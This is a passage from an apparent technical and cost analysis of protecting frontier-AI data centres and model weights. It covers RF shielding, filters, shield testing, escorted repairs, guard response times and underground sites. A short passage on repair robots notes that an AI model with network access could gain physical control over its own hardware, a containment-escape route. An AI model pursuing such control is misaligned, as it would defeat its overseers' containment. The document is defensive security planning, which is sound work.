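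A door that blocks radio signals does not necessarily block sound or intruders. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* reports that no door on the market meets both the usual SCIF sound requirement and the full NSA shielding requirement. Fitting a high-security lock into a shielded door also usually means modifying the lock, which voids its security rating. The usual solution is two doors, one for sound and security and one for radio signals, with a vestibule or a deep frame between them. DAVIS Construction, which builds SCIFs, lists doors rated for both sound and radio in its flyer *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*. The two accounts are compatible if these combined doors are rated below the full NSA shielding requirement.

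### Openings for power, data, air and coolant

A power cable that passed straight through the wall would carry signals out, so each conductor needs a filter that lets through the 50 or 60 Hz mains current and blocks higher frequencies. The NSA requires power filters to provide at least 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. A three-phase supply needs four filters, one for each phase and one for the neutral wire.

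Computers draw current in uneven pulses that can overheat a filter, so USACE recommends loading filters for such equipment to only half their rating. Supplying 100 MW to the example hall at 480 volts, the highest of the specification's standard voltages, takes about 120,000 amperes per phase. If each filter were rated at 1,000 amperes and carried 500, the hall would need 241 sets of four, or 964 filters. USACE also allows each filter to reduce the voltage by up to 2 per cent. At that limit, the filters would waste 2 MW if the whole loss became heat.

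Data is the easiest service to bring in. Optical fibre conducts no electricity, so it needs no filter and can pass through a narrow metal tube welded into the wall. Any metal wire that strengthens the cable has to stop outside. The shield does not prevent someone from sending data out along the fibre.

The tube works because a metal pipe carries radio waves only above a certain frequency, which rises as the pipe gets narrower. Lower-frequency waves fade along the pipe's length. USACE allows openings up to 100 mm across for an enclosure that must block signals up to 1 GHz. The limit is inversely proportional to frequency, so at 10 GHz it is about 10 mm. To reach 100 dB of attenuation, the tube must be at least five times as long as it is wide. Air enters through a honeycomb of such tubes, and a large water pipe needs a similar metal insert.

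This method is harder to use in a dense AI hall because nearly all the power that enters leaves as heat. Removing 100 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, the pipes need an open area of 1.2 square metres, or 152 pipes 100 mm across. With 10 mm channels, the incoming water needs about 15,000, and the return needs the same number. Narrow channels slow the flow and collect dirt, so the plant needs stronger pumps and finer filters.

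A pipe full of water lets through lower radio frequencies than an empty one of the same width, because radio waves travel roughly nine times more slowly in water than in air. Welding long metal pipes to both sides of the shield helps block these waves, but many liquid-cooled servers connect through flexible hoses. USACE requires hoses to change to metal pipe before they reach the shield.

An ordinary secure office doesn't have these difficulties on this scale. Its staff need fresh air, lighting and modest power, so a few filters and honeycomb vents are enough.

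### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues require Red Zone shielding for the office as well as the data hall, and they prefer builders to include it from the start. Besides wireless devices, the draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing in Red Zones, so researchers at two sites could not video call each other from their desks. The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for network cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

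Red Zone walls must also meet Sound Group 3 or 4. Under the SCIF specification, people outside a Group 3 room may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, and Group 4 is stricter. The groups correspond to ratings of at least 45 and 50, respectively, on the builders' scale for sound insulation. The USACE guide's default for shielded panels and doors is 30, so a shielded room needs extra layers to meet the sound rule.

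Inside Weight Enclaves, machines that process protected models also need shielded racks (the cabinets that hold servers). The draft specifies 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, citing NSA 94-106, but this requirement is ambiguous at low frequencies. NSA 94-106 uses that wording for power filters and sets the requirement for the enclosure itself in a separate chart. ETS-Lindgren markets its enclosure for NSA 94-106 applications, yet at 1 kHz it provides 80 dB less attenuation than the draft's wording requires, a factor of 10,000 in magnetic field strength. A developer that took the wording literally might have to pay for much heavier magnetic shielding than equipment sold for NSA use normally has. Thiergart and colleagues list the required attenuation as an open question, so developers should settle it before ordering racks.

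The draft gives no figure for the Red Zone walls, and the shielding of a room built to ICD 705 can be far weaker than that of one built to NSA 94-106. In Compliance Magazine explained in 2021 that ICD 705 set no numerical level of shielding and left a TEMPEST specialist to decide whether a SCIF needed any. If the specialist asks for shielding, contractors usually put a layer of metal foil between two layers of drywall. The foil extends only 15 to 20 cm onto the floor and ceiling, and the screws that hold the outer drywall pierce it. Hanging pipes and ducts from a foil-covered ceiling can add hundreds or even thousands more holes.

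The magazine compared measurements from two finished or nearly finished facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other had foil walls, a shielded floor and ceiling, radio-shielded doors, filters and treated pipes. Its shielding was weaker by at least 55 dB on average, a factor of more than 500 in field strength, and by up to 80 dB in places. The comparison covers only two buildings, and the weaker one had windows and a target of just 10 to 30 dB. Still, it suggests that a room built to ICD 705 may not perform to the NSA specification.

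### Shielding a building, a room or a rack

A developer could put its strongest shielding around the whole hall, a room within it, or each rack. Suppose the hall has 1,000 racks, each using 100 kW and measuring 0.8 metres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2.3 metres high. A room for 100 of them would take up a tenth of the floor.

| Option | Shielded surface | Shielded doors | Power and coolant openings |
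|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall, 1,000 racks | 88,000 m² | A few | Shared by 1,000 racks |
| Room for 100 racks | 10,500 m² | One or two | Shared by 100 racks |
| 100 separate racks | 1,100 m² | At least 100 | One set per rack |
| 1,000 separate racks | 11,000 m² | At least 1,000 | One set per rack |

Shielding racks separately takes only about an eighth of the metal needed to shield the hall, but each rack needs its own door seals, filters and pipe fittings. At four filters per rack, 1,000 racks need 4,000, although each filter is much smaller than those for the hall. Links between racks must also run on fibre, or every copper cable needs a filter. A factory can make and test the racks before delivery, which is easier than finding a bad weld in the hall's 110 kilometres of seam.

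Shielded racks also protect against a receiver hidden inside the hall, which a shield around the building cannot do. But a technician who opens a rack while its servers are running removes its protection. A rack enclosure may also have a short life, and so a high yearly cost, if the next generation of servers does not fit.

A shielded room seems the best compromise when only a small part of the hall handles protected weights. It avoids most of the difficult openings and lets technicians open the racks without breaking the shield. The advantage shrinks for a developer that trains its best model on the whole hall, because the room would have to enclose all of it. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether Weight Enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. The current draft requires shielding around the Red Zone and at the rack. The two layers together should be stronger than either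 alone, although their attenuations in decibels do not always add up exactly.

### The Army's cost model

USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a simple method for early budgets. The planner multiplies the cost per square foot of an ordinary office by one factor for construction and, separately, by another for security labour, then adds both amounts to the ordinary cost of the building. Security labour is mainly people who watch the builders so that nobody can hide a listening device in a wall. The method sets the level of observation at 25 per cent for the highest risk category and 9 per cent for the lowest.

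The Army's sample is an unshielded 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States, in the lowest risk category. The example office is 100,000 square feet, needs shielding and faces the highest risk.

| Input | Sample: construction | Sample: security labour | Example office: construction | Example office: security labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
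| Shielding or soundproofing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local labour | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Added cost per square foot | $202 | $227 | $353 | $328 |

In the sample, the SCIF's added costs total $429 a square foot, or $3.2 million, calculated from an ordinary office price of $252.40 a square foot. The SCIF occupies 17 per cent of a brigade headquarters that would otherwise cost $7 million, and raises the building's cost by 46 per cent.

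The example office would cost an extra $681 a square foot, or $68.1 million. Annualised at 13 per cent, that is $8.9 million a year, more than twice the $3.45 million estimate for time lost at the door. Shielding accounts for $20.2 million of the total. Moving from the lowest risk category to the highest accounts for another $10.1 million, all of it for monitoring the builders.

Nearly half of the $68.1 million is security labour. Cutting it would be a poor saving for a private developer at SL5, because the assumed attacker has years to prepare and could bribe or recruit someone on the building crew. Building abroad raises the cost of this labour. In the Army's second sample, the same 7,500-square-foot SCIF in a friendly foreign country costs an extra $782 a square foot instead of $429, mostly because it needs more security staff.

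The bulletin expired in October 2014, and its prices are even older. Assuming an ordinary office now costs $400 a square foot, the same factors give $108 million, or $14 million a year. On the other hand, the $252.40 base price was for a small space, and large offices usually cost less per square foot. The model also uses the same shielding factor whether the room needs foil for 40 dB or welded steel for 100 dB.

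The model estimates costs for offices and is a poor guide to data halls. Multiplying its $681 per square foot by the hall's 430,000 square feet gives $293 million, about a quarter of the $1.2 billion for the hall's building, land and utility works. But the model has no input for power or coolant, so this figure omits the cost of 964 large filters and thousands of cooling channels. It may also overstate other costs, since a hall has fewer partitions and finishes than an office. An engineer's estimate for a particular hall would be much more reliable.

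### Current market prices

Published prices for SCIF construction in 2025 and 2026 range from about $350 to over $1,000 a square foot. These figures tend to come from companies that build secure rooms or sell products and advice for them. Such companies can benefit from quoting a low starting price to attract customers, or a high one to persuade them to pay for early advice or a ready-made room. The figures give a useful range but don't show what buyers paid.

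At these prices, 100,000 square feet would cost between $35 million and over $100 million. It is often unclear whether a price includes the ordinary office, the shielding or the people who watch the builders. The Army's figure for the shielded example, including the ordinary office, is $934 a square foot in 2012 prices, so a current price of $350 is unlikely to cover everything in the Army's estimate. It may cover a small amount of foil and soundproofing in an existing building.

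### The 2025 changes to ICD 705

SCIF prices could rise further if recent accounts of the rules are correct. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a client briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a revision of ICD 705 earlier that year as the largest since 2010. It says SCIFs must now have stronger radio shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors, along with TEMPEST measures such as filtered power and shielded cables. DAVIS Construction gives the minimum shielding as 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. A fixed requirement would be a substantial change from rules that left shielding to a specialist's judgement.

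Official documents offer less support. ODNI's directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), took effect on 26 May 2010. Thiergart and colleagues still cited that version in March 2026, along with technical specifications from 2020. Neither the law firm nor the builder names an official document containing the new requirements, and both sell services to people who have to comply.

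Their dates also differ. The law firm says a revision is already in force and allows four to five years to comply, while the builder calls the changes "upcoming" and puts compliance in 2025 to 2027. The Security Industry Association described a January 2025 memorandum that sets a deadline of the end of 2028. The trade may have confused a deadline for older SCIFs to meet the existing directive with new technical guidance that is not public. Until an official text clarifies the requirement, a developer should treat 40 dB as a plausible planning figure and ask a TEMPEST specialist before signing a building contract.

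By the Army model's rough estimate, compulsory shielding would raise the extra cost of the 7,500-square-foot sample from $429 to $631 a square foot, an increase of 47 per cent. Foil that gives 40 dB should cost less, since the Army's factor also covers much stronger shielding.

### Retrofitting or building new

Stolley and colleagues expect many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild, and warn that a retrofit may cost more than starting again. Even if their account of the rules is wrong, this is plausible on engineering grounds. To install a shield in an existing room, workers have to strip the walls, lift the floor, and then seal around pipes and brackets that were installed without a shield in mind. USACE similarly warns that leaving the shield until late in the design of a new building raises costs.

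The occupants also have to leave during the work. For the example office, shielding costs $20.2 million in the Army model if the builder includes it from the start. A retrofit adds the cost of a temporary secure office. At an assumed rent of $100 a square foot, a year in an office of the same size costs $10 million. If each of the 500 staff loses a month of work in total to the two moves, the developer loses another $11.5 million. The rent and lost work would together double the cost of the shielding, before any demolition. A tenant may also need the landlord's consent, and has little time to recover the money if the lease ends in a few years.

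Government accreditation typically takes another 12 to 18 months, according to Stolley and colleagues. A private Red Zone avoids that wait because the company accredits it, but this means there is no independent check.

Retrofitting a working data hall would be far more expensive. An idle hall loses about $90,000 an hour, or $65 million in a 30-day month, so a six-month closure would cost roughly $390 million, more than the Army model's total for securing the whole floor area. A developer that may want SL5 later could limit the risk by installing the floor shield, the welded wall plates for pipes and cables, and space for filters before the first servers arrive. It could add the removable parts, such as doors and shielded racks, when it decides to activate SL5.

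## Repairs, guards and shielding tests in a restricted hall

A shielded hall performs best on the day it passes its acceptance test. After that, the doors wear with use, damp gets into the seams and contractors want to add cables. Servers also break every day, and each repair may bring an outsider into a space that the security rules are meant to keep almost empty.

### How a shield decays

Most public guidance on maintaining shielding was written for military buildings designed to survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. TEMPEST shields, which keep signals in rather than a pulse out, use the same steel, doors and filters and wear out in the same ways. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*, a chapter of an older military engineering guide, covers both kinds of shield. The likely faults it lists include corroded seams, cracked welds, dirty or bent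 door contacts and loose grounding connections.

Doors need the most maintenance because each use rubs the spring fingers in the frame, and dirt or corrosion on them breaks the electrical contact. Maintenance staff have to clean and lubricate the contacts, replace worn ones and sometimes replate the metal they press against. Sliding doors driven by compressed air need far less work. The guide's lowest-maintenance option is a metal passage with no door contacts, which blocks radio waves in the same way as the narrow tubes for air and water. The NORAD air-defence complex in Colorado uses one. A passage large enough to walk through blocks only frequencies below roughly 70 MHz. That is enough at NORAD because the rock overhead weakens higher frequencies, but an AI hall that has to contain signals up to 10 GHz still needs doors.

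Filters are harder to monitor because they can fail without anyone noticing. A power filter contains capacitors that divert high-frequency signals to ground. If a capacitor fails as a short circuit, the power supply malfunctions and somebody investigates. If it fails as a break in the circuit, power still flows normally, but the signals that the filter should stop also get through, and only a test will reveal the fault.

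The guide also warns about uncontrolled changes, typically a cable that someone runs through a simple hole drilled in the shield. AI halls seem especially prone to such changes because each new generation of servers may need different power and cooling connections.

### Test methods and intervals

The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), known as MIL-STD-188-125-1, sets out a full shielding test. A crew places a transmitting antenna outside the shield and a receiving antenna inside, 3.05 metres apart. They calculate the shielding effectiveness by comparing the received signal with one sent over the same distance in the open.

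The standard divides the shield into squares no more than 3.05 metres across and adds a test point at every door, vent, pipe and electrical entry. The crew tests each square and added point at a minimum of 380 frequencies between 10 kHz and 1 GHz, in each of two antenna orientations. The roof and walls of the example hall cover 48,000 square metres, or about 5,200 squares, so a full test would produce roughly four million readings. Crews can skip the floor if they cannot reach its underside, which would leave almost half of the hall's shield untested.

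This method is a modified version of IEEE 299, the general engineering standard for measuring shielded enclosures. IEEE 299 normally runs from 9 kHz to 18 GHz, which includes the 1–10 GHz range that the military procedure omits and the SL5 draft includes. It applies to enclosures at least 2 metres long in every dimension, and a companion standard, IEEE 299.1, covers boxes up to 2 metres. A server rack 0.8 metres wide and 2.3 metres high is too narrow for the first standard and too tall for the second, so the buyer and the manufacturer should agree on a test method in the contract.

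The 1998 standard requires a full retest at least every seven years, with the same pass mark as the original test. Between retests, staff carry out inspections and use a permanently installed antenna loop or similar device to detect large changes. After a repair, only the affected area needs a new test. The standard also requires labels on every part that the shield depends on, a stock list of spares, and training for maintenance staff. The military has since revised the standard. GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* lists a 2021 version, with controlled distribution, and describes periodic retesting as still compulsory. An AI developer would probably need to test more often, because it is likely to replace its servers within seven years.

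There appears to be no published price for testing or maintaining a shield of this size. The military handbook might help with planning, but EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-423, Military Handbook* (1993) marks it as a controlled document outside the public domain. If each of the 5,200 squares takes half an hour, with a crew of three at $150 an hour each and two escorts at $100 each, the test would take 2,600 hours and cost roughly $1.69 million, or about $240,000 a year over seven years. One crew would need 65 working weeks, so several would have to work in parallel.

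The crews would also have to work while the servers are running, because shutting the hall for a single day costs about $2.2 million, more than the whole test. But electrical noise from the servers can hide a weak leak.

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Pulse Survivability Program* (2022) requires the command that owns a building to pay for its upkeep and testing, and for correcting any weakness that the command's own alterations cause. A developer could similarly make the team that wants a new cable pay for installing it and retesting the shielding. This would discourage unnecessary openings, but it might also tempt teams to drill holes without telling anyone.

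### One repair under the SL5 draft

When a chip in a Weight Enclave stops responding, software restarts the job on a spare machine, and an engineer elsewhere on the protected network tries to fix the fault by restarting the affected machine or reloading its firmware. In an ordinary data centre, the manufacturer's support staff might also log in over the internet, but the air gap rules this out. Some faults that could be fixed remotely in an ordinary data centre therefore require a visit to the hall.

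Remote repair has its own risk. Engineers usually do it through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server that works even when the main machine has crashed. Anyone who takes over the controller gets much the same power over the server as the engineers. Guo and Tomlinson list such a takeover among the threats to AI data centres.

If the remote fixes fail, a technician from the manufacturer has to open the rack. The technician goes through the same device checks as the staff and enters through the vestibule. Thiergart and colleagues allow people into a Red Zone unescorted only if they have SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. Everyone else, even an employee one level below, needs a continuous escort with that clearance, and the site must log everything the visitor does.

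The draft also applies two-person integrity, and the visiting technician does not count as an authorised person. On a plain reading, two authorised people must therefore accompany a lone technician. On a looser reading, one could be enough if a second is already working elsewhere in the hall. The draft does not specify how close the second person must be, which matters in a hall 200 metres long.

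The technician cannot plug in a laptop and run the manufacturer's diagnostic program, because the Weight Enclave accepts only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Once the new part is in place, the chip has to prove its identity and firmware before other chips exchange data with it. If the old part can store data, a cautious developer will destroy it, even if that means losing a warranty refund.

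An escort can easily see a visitor wander off, photograph a screen or pocket a drive. Skilled sabotage is much harder to spot. For example, an escort with no hardware training would not notice that a technician was fitting a tampered board.

### How often the machines break

The most detailed public record of faults is in Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta trained the largest of them on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which are no longer the newest, and logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips caused 148, chip memory 72, and network switches and cables 35. Most of the rest came from software bugs and unplanned maintenance.

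Staff had to intervene significantly only three times to restart the training. The job usually restarted on other machines, and someone may still have had to replace the broken part later.

With eight chips in each server, the Llama 3 log implies about 3.0 hardware faults per 1,000 server-days. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024), also from Meta, reports about 6.5 and 2.3 server failures per 1,000 server-days for two older research clusters. The Llama 3 rate is therefore plausible, but rates for newer, liquid-cooled racks could be quite different.

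Suppose each of the example hall's 1,000 racks has 72 chips, in 18 removable trays of four. At the Llama 3 rate, the hall's 72,000 chips would have about 9,700 hardware faults a year, or 27 a day. Meta's log records the causes of faults but not how many needed physical repair. A broken cable always needs it, but a chip that reports an error sometimes recovers after a restart. If half the faults need physical repair, technicians would make about 4,850 repairs a year, or 13 a day.

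### The cost of escorts

If each repair takes two hours, including entry and paperwork, one technician working alone would spend 9,700 hours a year on repairs. With two escorts, the total rises to 29,100 hours, 19,400 of them for the escorts. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the developer needs 11 people with the highest clearance just to escort technicians. At $100 an hour, they would cost $1.94 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the hall's yearly cost. If every hardware fault required someone to fix it in person and each repair took four hours, the cost would quadruple to $7.8 million.

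Waiting for an escort can cost far more. If a training job needs every chip in the hall, one broken tray stops them all, which costs $90,000 an hour. With 13 such repairs a day, waiting an hour for each would waste $1.2 million a day. Spare machines that are already installed and connected prevent this because the job can restart without the broken tray.

Shielded racks add another cost that a shielded room avoids. If the rules require servers to be off whenever a rack is open, a two-hour repair idles 72 chips instead of four. At $1.25 per chip-hour, that is $180 a repair, or about $870,000 a year.

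### Spare machines, daily rounds and in-house technicians

Each spare tray costs about $44,000 a year in unused computing. If technicians clear the backlog every day, 21 spares are enough for most days and cost about $920,000 a year. An ordinary hall would keep some spares as well, so only part of this is a security cost.

Leaving broken machines in place to avoid paying for escorts rarely saves money. A broken tray wastes $5 of computing an hour and the two escorts for its repair cost $400, so after 80 hours, a little over three days, the lost computing costs more than the escorts. With no repairs at all, the hall would lose up to 27 per cent of its trays in a year.

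Grouping repairs into daily rounds is a better way to save money. Suppose 40 minutes of each two-hour visit go on entry, tool checks and paperwork. Replacing 13 separate visits a day with one long visit by each of three teams then cuts escort time from 19,400 to 14,400 hours a year and saves $500,000 annually. Weekly rounds would save only about another $30,000 in labour, because teams on daily rounds already spend most of their day on repairs, and would require about 90 more spare trays, at a cost of $4 million. Batching also has a security drawback, since a tired escort is likely to pay less attention to a fourth or fifth repair than to the first.

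The developer could also employ technicians with SenL-5 clearance, who can work in pairs without an escort. The table uses assumed rates of $100 an hour for each of these technicians and each escort, and $60 an hour for a technician from the manufacturer.

| Arrangement | People per repair | Person-hours a year | Labour cost | Extra over an ordinary hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hall, one outside technician | 1 | 9,700 | $0.58 million | none |
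| Outside technician and two cleared staff | 3 | 29,100 | $2.52 million | $1.94 million |
| Outside technician and one escort, with another cleared person already in the hall | 2 | 19,400 | $1.55 million | $0.97 million |
| Two cleared technicians | 2 | 19,400 | $1.94 million | $1.36 million |
| Two cleared technicians on daily rounds | 2 | 14,400 | $1.44 million | $0.86 million |

Cleared technicians seem to be the safest option in the table, though not the cheapest. They work in pairs, and because both understand the hardware, each can tell whether the other is doing something wrong. They also replace the escorts, so the number of people with the highest clearance does not rise. The main danger is collusion, since two skilled insiders who work together every day could do more damage than an escort and a stranger. Changing the pairs regularly makes collusion harder.

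The manufacturer may refuse to honour a warranty if its own technicians did not do the work, and some faults need its specialists. To be vetted, SenL-5 staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, give interviews and repeat the screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that a private company can vet people thoroughly enough to guard against the attackers they have in mind.

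### Guards and response times

A guard post staffed around the clock requires 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours of work a year. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, the post needs about 4.9 employees.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of security guards at about $38,000 a year in May 2024. If benefits and payroll taxes add a third, one permanently staffed post costs about $250,000 a year. A guard who may have to confront armed intruders needs more training and is likely to earn more. At the median pay for police patrol officers, about $76,000, the post would cost roughly $490,000 a year.

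The alarm-response limits determine where the guards must be. Suppose an operator takes a minute to check an alarm and call the responders, who take another minute to get through the vestibule. The far corner of the example hall is 300 metres along the aisles from a door in the middle of one wall, which takes two and a half minutes at a slow run. These steps take four and a half minutes in total, so to reach the corner within five minutes, the responders must be based within about 60 metres of the door. The hall therefore needs its own team.

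With a 15-minute limit, the same delays leave 10.5 minutes for driving, enough to cover about 5 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, so one team could serve several buildings. If arriving at the building counts as a response, even a team with a 5-minute limit could be based up to 2 kilometres away. The developer should therefore define a response before deciding where to put the guardhouse.

The longer limit cannot apply to a hall of running servers, but it could apply to the office if staff locked every drive and document in approved containers each night. If the office and three neighbouring buildings shared a two-person team, the cost per building would be about $245,000 a year instead of $980,000.

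The Red Zone rules also apply to responders. A guard without SenL-5 clearance would need an escort even to answer an alarm, so the practical solution is a pair of cleared guards, who together satisfy two-person integrity. Adding a guard at the entrance and an operator watching the alarms makes four permanent posts, which require about 20 employees and cost roughly $1.5 million a year. An ordinary data centre would already staff the entrance and alarm posts, so the extra cost is close to $1 million.

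Using the responders as repair escorts could save much of the escort bill, since they spend most of their time waiting, but it would also give an attacker an easy way to leave an outside technician alone at an open rack. A false alarm at the far end of the hall would draw both escorts away. If they took the technician out first, they would miss the five-minute limit.

### Patrol robots

Tangermann's *AI Data Center Security Guards Are Not Human* relays a Business Insider account of data centres using four-legged robots to patrol their perimeters. With the right sensors, the robots can also detect leaks, unusual sounds and overheating equipment. The evidence of demand comes from executives at two manufacturers. The Ghost Robotics executive said the company's robots assist human guards and do not replace them.

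Robots save money only if the site can then remove a guard post. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 and lasts five years. With capital at 10 per cent a year, that is about $40,000 a year, and servicing and software add another $40,000. If the robot replaces a permanent foot patrol, the site saves about $170,000 a year. If the guard stays, the site spends $80,000 more a year and gets more frequent patrols. A robot cannot detain an intruder, so the site still needs the same number of responders to meet the five-minute limit.

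Robots of this kind rely on wireless links, so they could work outside the building but not in a Red Zone. Even outside, an attacker who hacked one would gain a moving camera that the guards are used to ignoring.

A robot that replaced failed trays inside the hall would be more valuable, since it could remove most of the escort cost. It would need a wired connection and enough dexterity to handle coolant hoses and cables. It would also weaken containment, because an AI model with access to the network could gain physical control over the hardware it runs on. The robot's controls would therefore need a separate network, and a person would need to approve each job.

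## Building and maintaining underground facilities

Thick rock or buried concrete can absorb a blast that would wreck a steel-shielded hall. After drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, more of the industry began to discuss going underground, but few operators have done so. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes such sites as an expensive niche. The best cost records come from a mine, a physics laboratory and an air-defence base.

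### Mines, old bunkers and new construction

Reusing a mine gives a developer a large space that is already dug. The best-documented example is Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine in western Norway. It lies 700 metres inside a mountain and 60 metres below sea level, according to DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a trade-press article. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a merger filing by the investment company taking over the site, lists AI developers among the customers. It reports about 40 MW online and another 40 MW under construction. DCD reported 80 MW already in use, but the filing seems more reliable because it was made to a competition authority, and 3i Infrastructure, the fund making the investment, gives similar figures of 37 MW online and 43 MW under construction. Lefdal will still have less capacity than the example hall when construction finishes.

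Old military bunkers have thick walls and blast doors, but they are hard to enlarge, and their original power and cooling systems were designed for people and much less powerful electronics. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a former military site inside a mountain that now has six data halls and draws cooling water from 100 metres down in a fjord, a source that a bunker on an inland plain lacks.

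With new construction, the developer chooses the site and layout but pays for all the digging. Builders blast caverns out of firm rock, while in soil they dig a pit, build a concrete shelter in it and bury the roof. The builders of the NORAD complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado used 1.5 million pounds of explosives to remove 690,000 tons of rock for 4.5 acres of space, according to Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998).

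### What the rock protects and what stays outside

Rock stops drones, truck bombs and fragments, hides the machines from view, and makes it very slow to break in anywhere except the entrances. It also weakens radio signals, but the amount depends on depth, moisture and frequency, so a developer would have to measure the effect before installing less steel. It does not protect against a dishonest employee or data leaving over a cable.

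An underground site still needs entrances, power lines, fibre routes, air intakes and a way to release heat, all of which reach the surface. Datacenter Forum reports that Lefdal put its transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. But the electricity still comes from the regional grid, whose lines anyone can reach. Backup generators installed underground also need a supply of air and an outlet for exhaust.

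Damage to the cooling would stop work fastest, even though the bunker would still protect the chips and the model weights. The example hall's cooling loop might hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. If an attacker destroyed the equipment that releases the heat, the hall's 100 MW of heat would warm that water by 10°C in seven minutes, and the chips would have to shut down soon afterwards. Storing one day's heat at the same temperature rise would take about 206,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill more than 80 Olympic swimming pools.

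Depth also does not guarantee protection against the most powerful weapons. A military historian told The Denver Post in *Does the Cold War Bunker Inside Colorado’s Cheyenne Mountain* (2025) that American strategists had recognised by the late 1960s that accurate missiles could defeat the Cheyenne Mountain bunker.

### Testing the bunker prices

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, gives the most specific prices for underground data centres. They come from Larry Hall, whose Kansas company, Survival Condo, sells bunkers. Hall said that a new nuclear-hardened data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 a square foot, twice the cost of building above ground. A concrete shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. The cheapest facility his firm had priced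 was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or $833 a square foot. An earlier Semafor article gives the same size for Hall's own residential bunker, so the quote may be for that building. Hall gains from interest in bunkers, and his figures are quotes, not completed sales.

The claim that bunkers cost twice as much as ordinary data centres depends on which figure is used for the ordinary ones. Quartz (2026) reports an average of $960 a square foot for data centres in the year to November 2025, up from $534 a year earlier. The $960 figure fits Hall's ratio. RSMeans, which publishes construction costs for estimators, gives a national average of about $500 for a new data centre, which would make a bunker four times as expensive.

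The $200 million figure is too low for the building it describes. At $2,000 a square foot, it pays for 100,000 square feet. Jones compares the average data centre to a Manhattan block or Trafalgar Square. A single floor covering the building land of a Manhattan block, roughly 120,000 to 180,000 square feet, would cost $240 million to $360 million, and one covering Trafalgar Square, about 130,000 square feet, would cost $260 million. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet for data centres from before the AI boom, so $200 million would pay for only the smallest of those. The example hall, at 430,000 square feet, would cost $860 million.

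Construction costs at Sanford Underground Research Facility, a physics laboratory in a former gold mine in South Dakota, provide an independent check. Kiewit-Alberici's *Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) Far Site Conventional Facilities (FSCF) Project* (2023), a contractor's slide deck, lists $204 million to excavate three caverns for a neutrino experiment and $150 million to fit them out. Each cavern is roughly 60 by 90 by 600 feet, according to Alberici, one of the contractors. If the 90 feet is the height, the three have 108,000 square feet of floor in total. The laboratory has proposed two more caverns, each 66 by 330 feet, at about $100 million plus $60 million for outfitting.

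| Project | Floor area (sq ft) | Excavation or shell, per sq ft | With fit-out, per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bunker, Hall's price | 100,000 | $2,000 | not given |
| Three neutrino caverns | 108,000 | $1,890 | $3,280 |
| Two proposed caverns | 43,560 | $2,300 | $3,670 |

The Sanford caverns are nearly a mile underground and much taller than a data hall, so they should cost more per square foot than a shallow bunker. Hall's figure of $2,000 per square foot therefore looks plausible for an empty shelter but too low for a finished data centre.

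Cheyenne Mountain is a less useful guide to costs. It cost $142 million to build in the 1960s. Route Fifty cites a GAO estimate that building it again in 1998 would have cost $18 billion, but adjusting the original cost for general inflation gives less than $0.8 billion. The larger figure may include electronics, or it may be a mistake.

Price per square foot is a poor measure of what an AI hall costs. The example hall's building, land and utility works cost $1.2 billion, which is already about $2,800 a square foot above ground, mostly because of the power and cooling it needs. An underground shelter would replace the ordinary walls and roof but not the electrical plant. If half of the $860 million is extra cost, it adds $430 million, or $56 million a year at 13 per cent, which is 7 per cent of the hall's yearly cost. If all of it is extra, it adds $112 million a year, or 13 per cent of the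 hall's yearly cost.

A denser layout would cost far less. At 5 square metres per rack, including aisles, the hall's 1,000 racks would fit into 54,000 square feet, the size of the $45 million bunker. But they would leave no room for pumps, transformers or heat exchangers, and the bunker would need 100 MW of power and cooling that its builders did not plan for.

Lefdal's chief commercial officer, whose job is to sell space in the mine, told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that building there costs 40 to 50 per cent as much as building above ground. If that applied to the example hall's full $1.2 billion cost, it would save at least $600 million. The claim is easier to believe for the structure alone, because a mine supplies walls and a roof but not transformers or pumps.

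### How long construction takes

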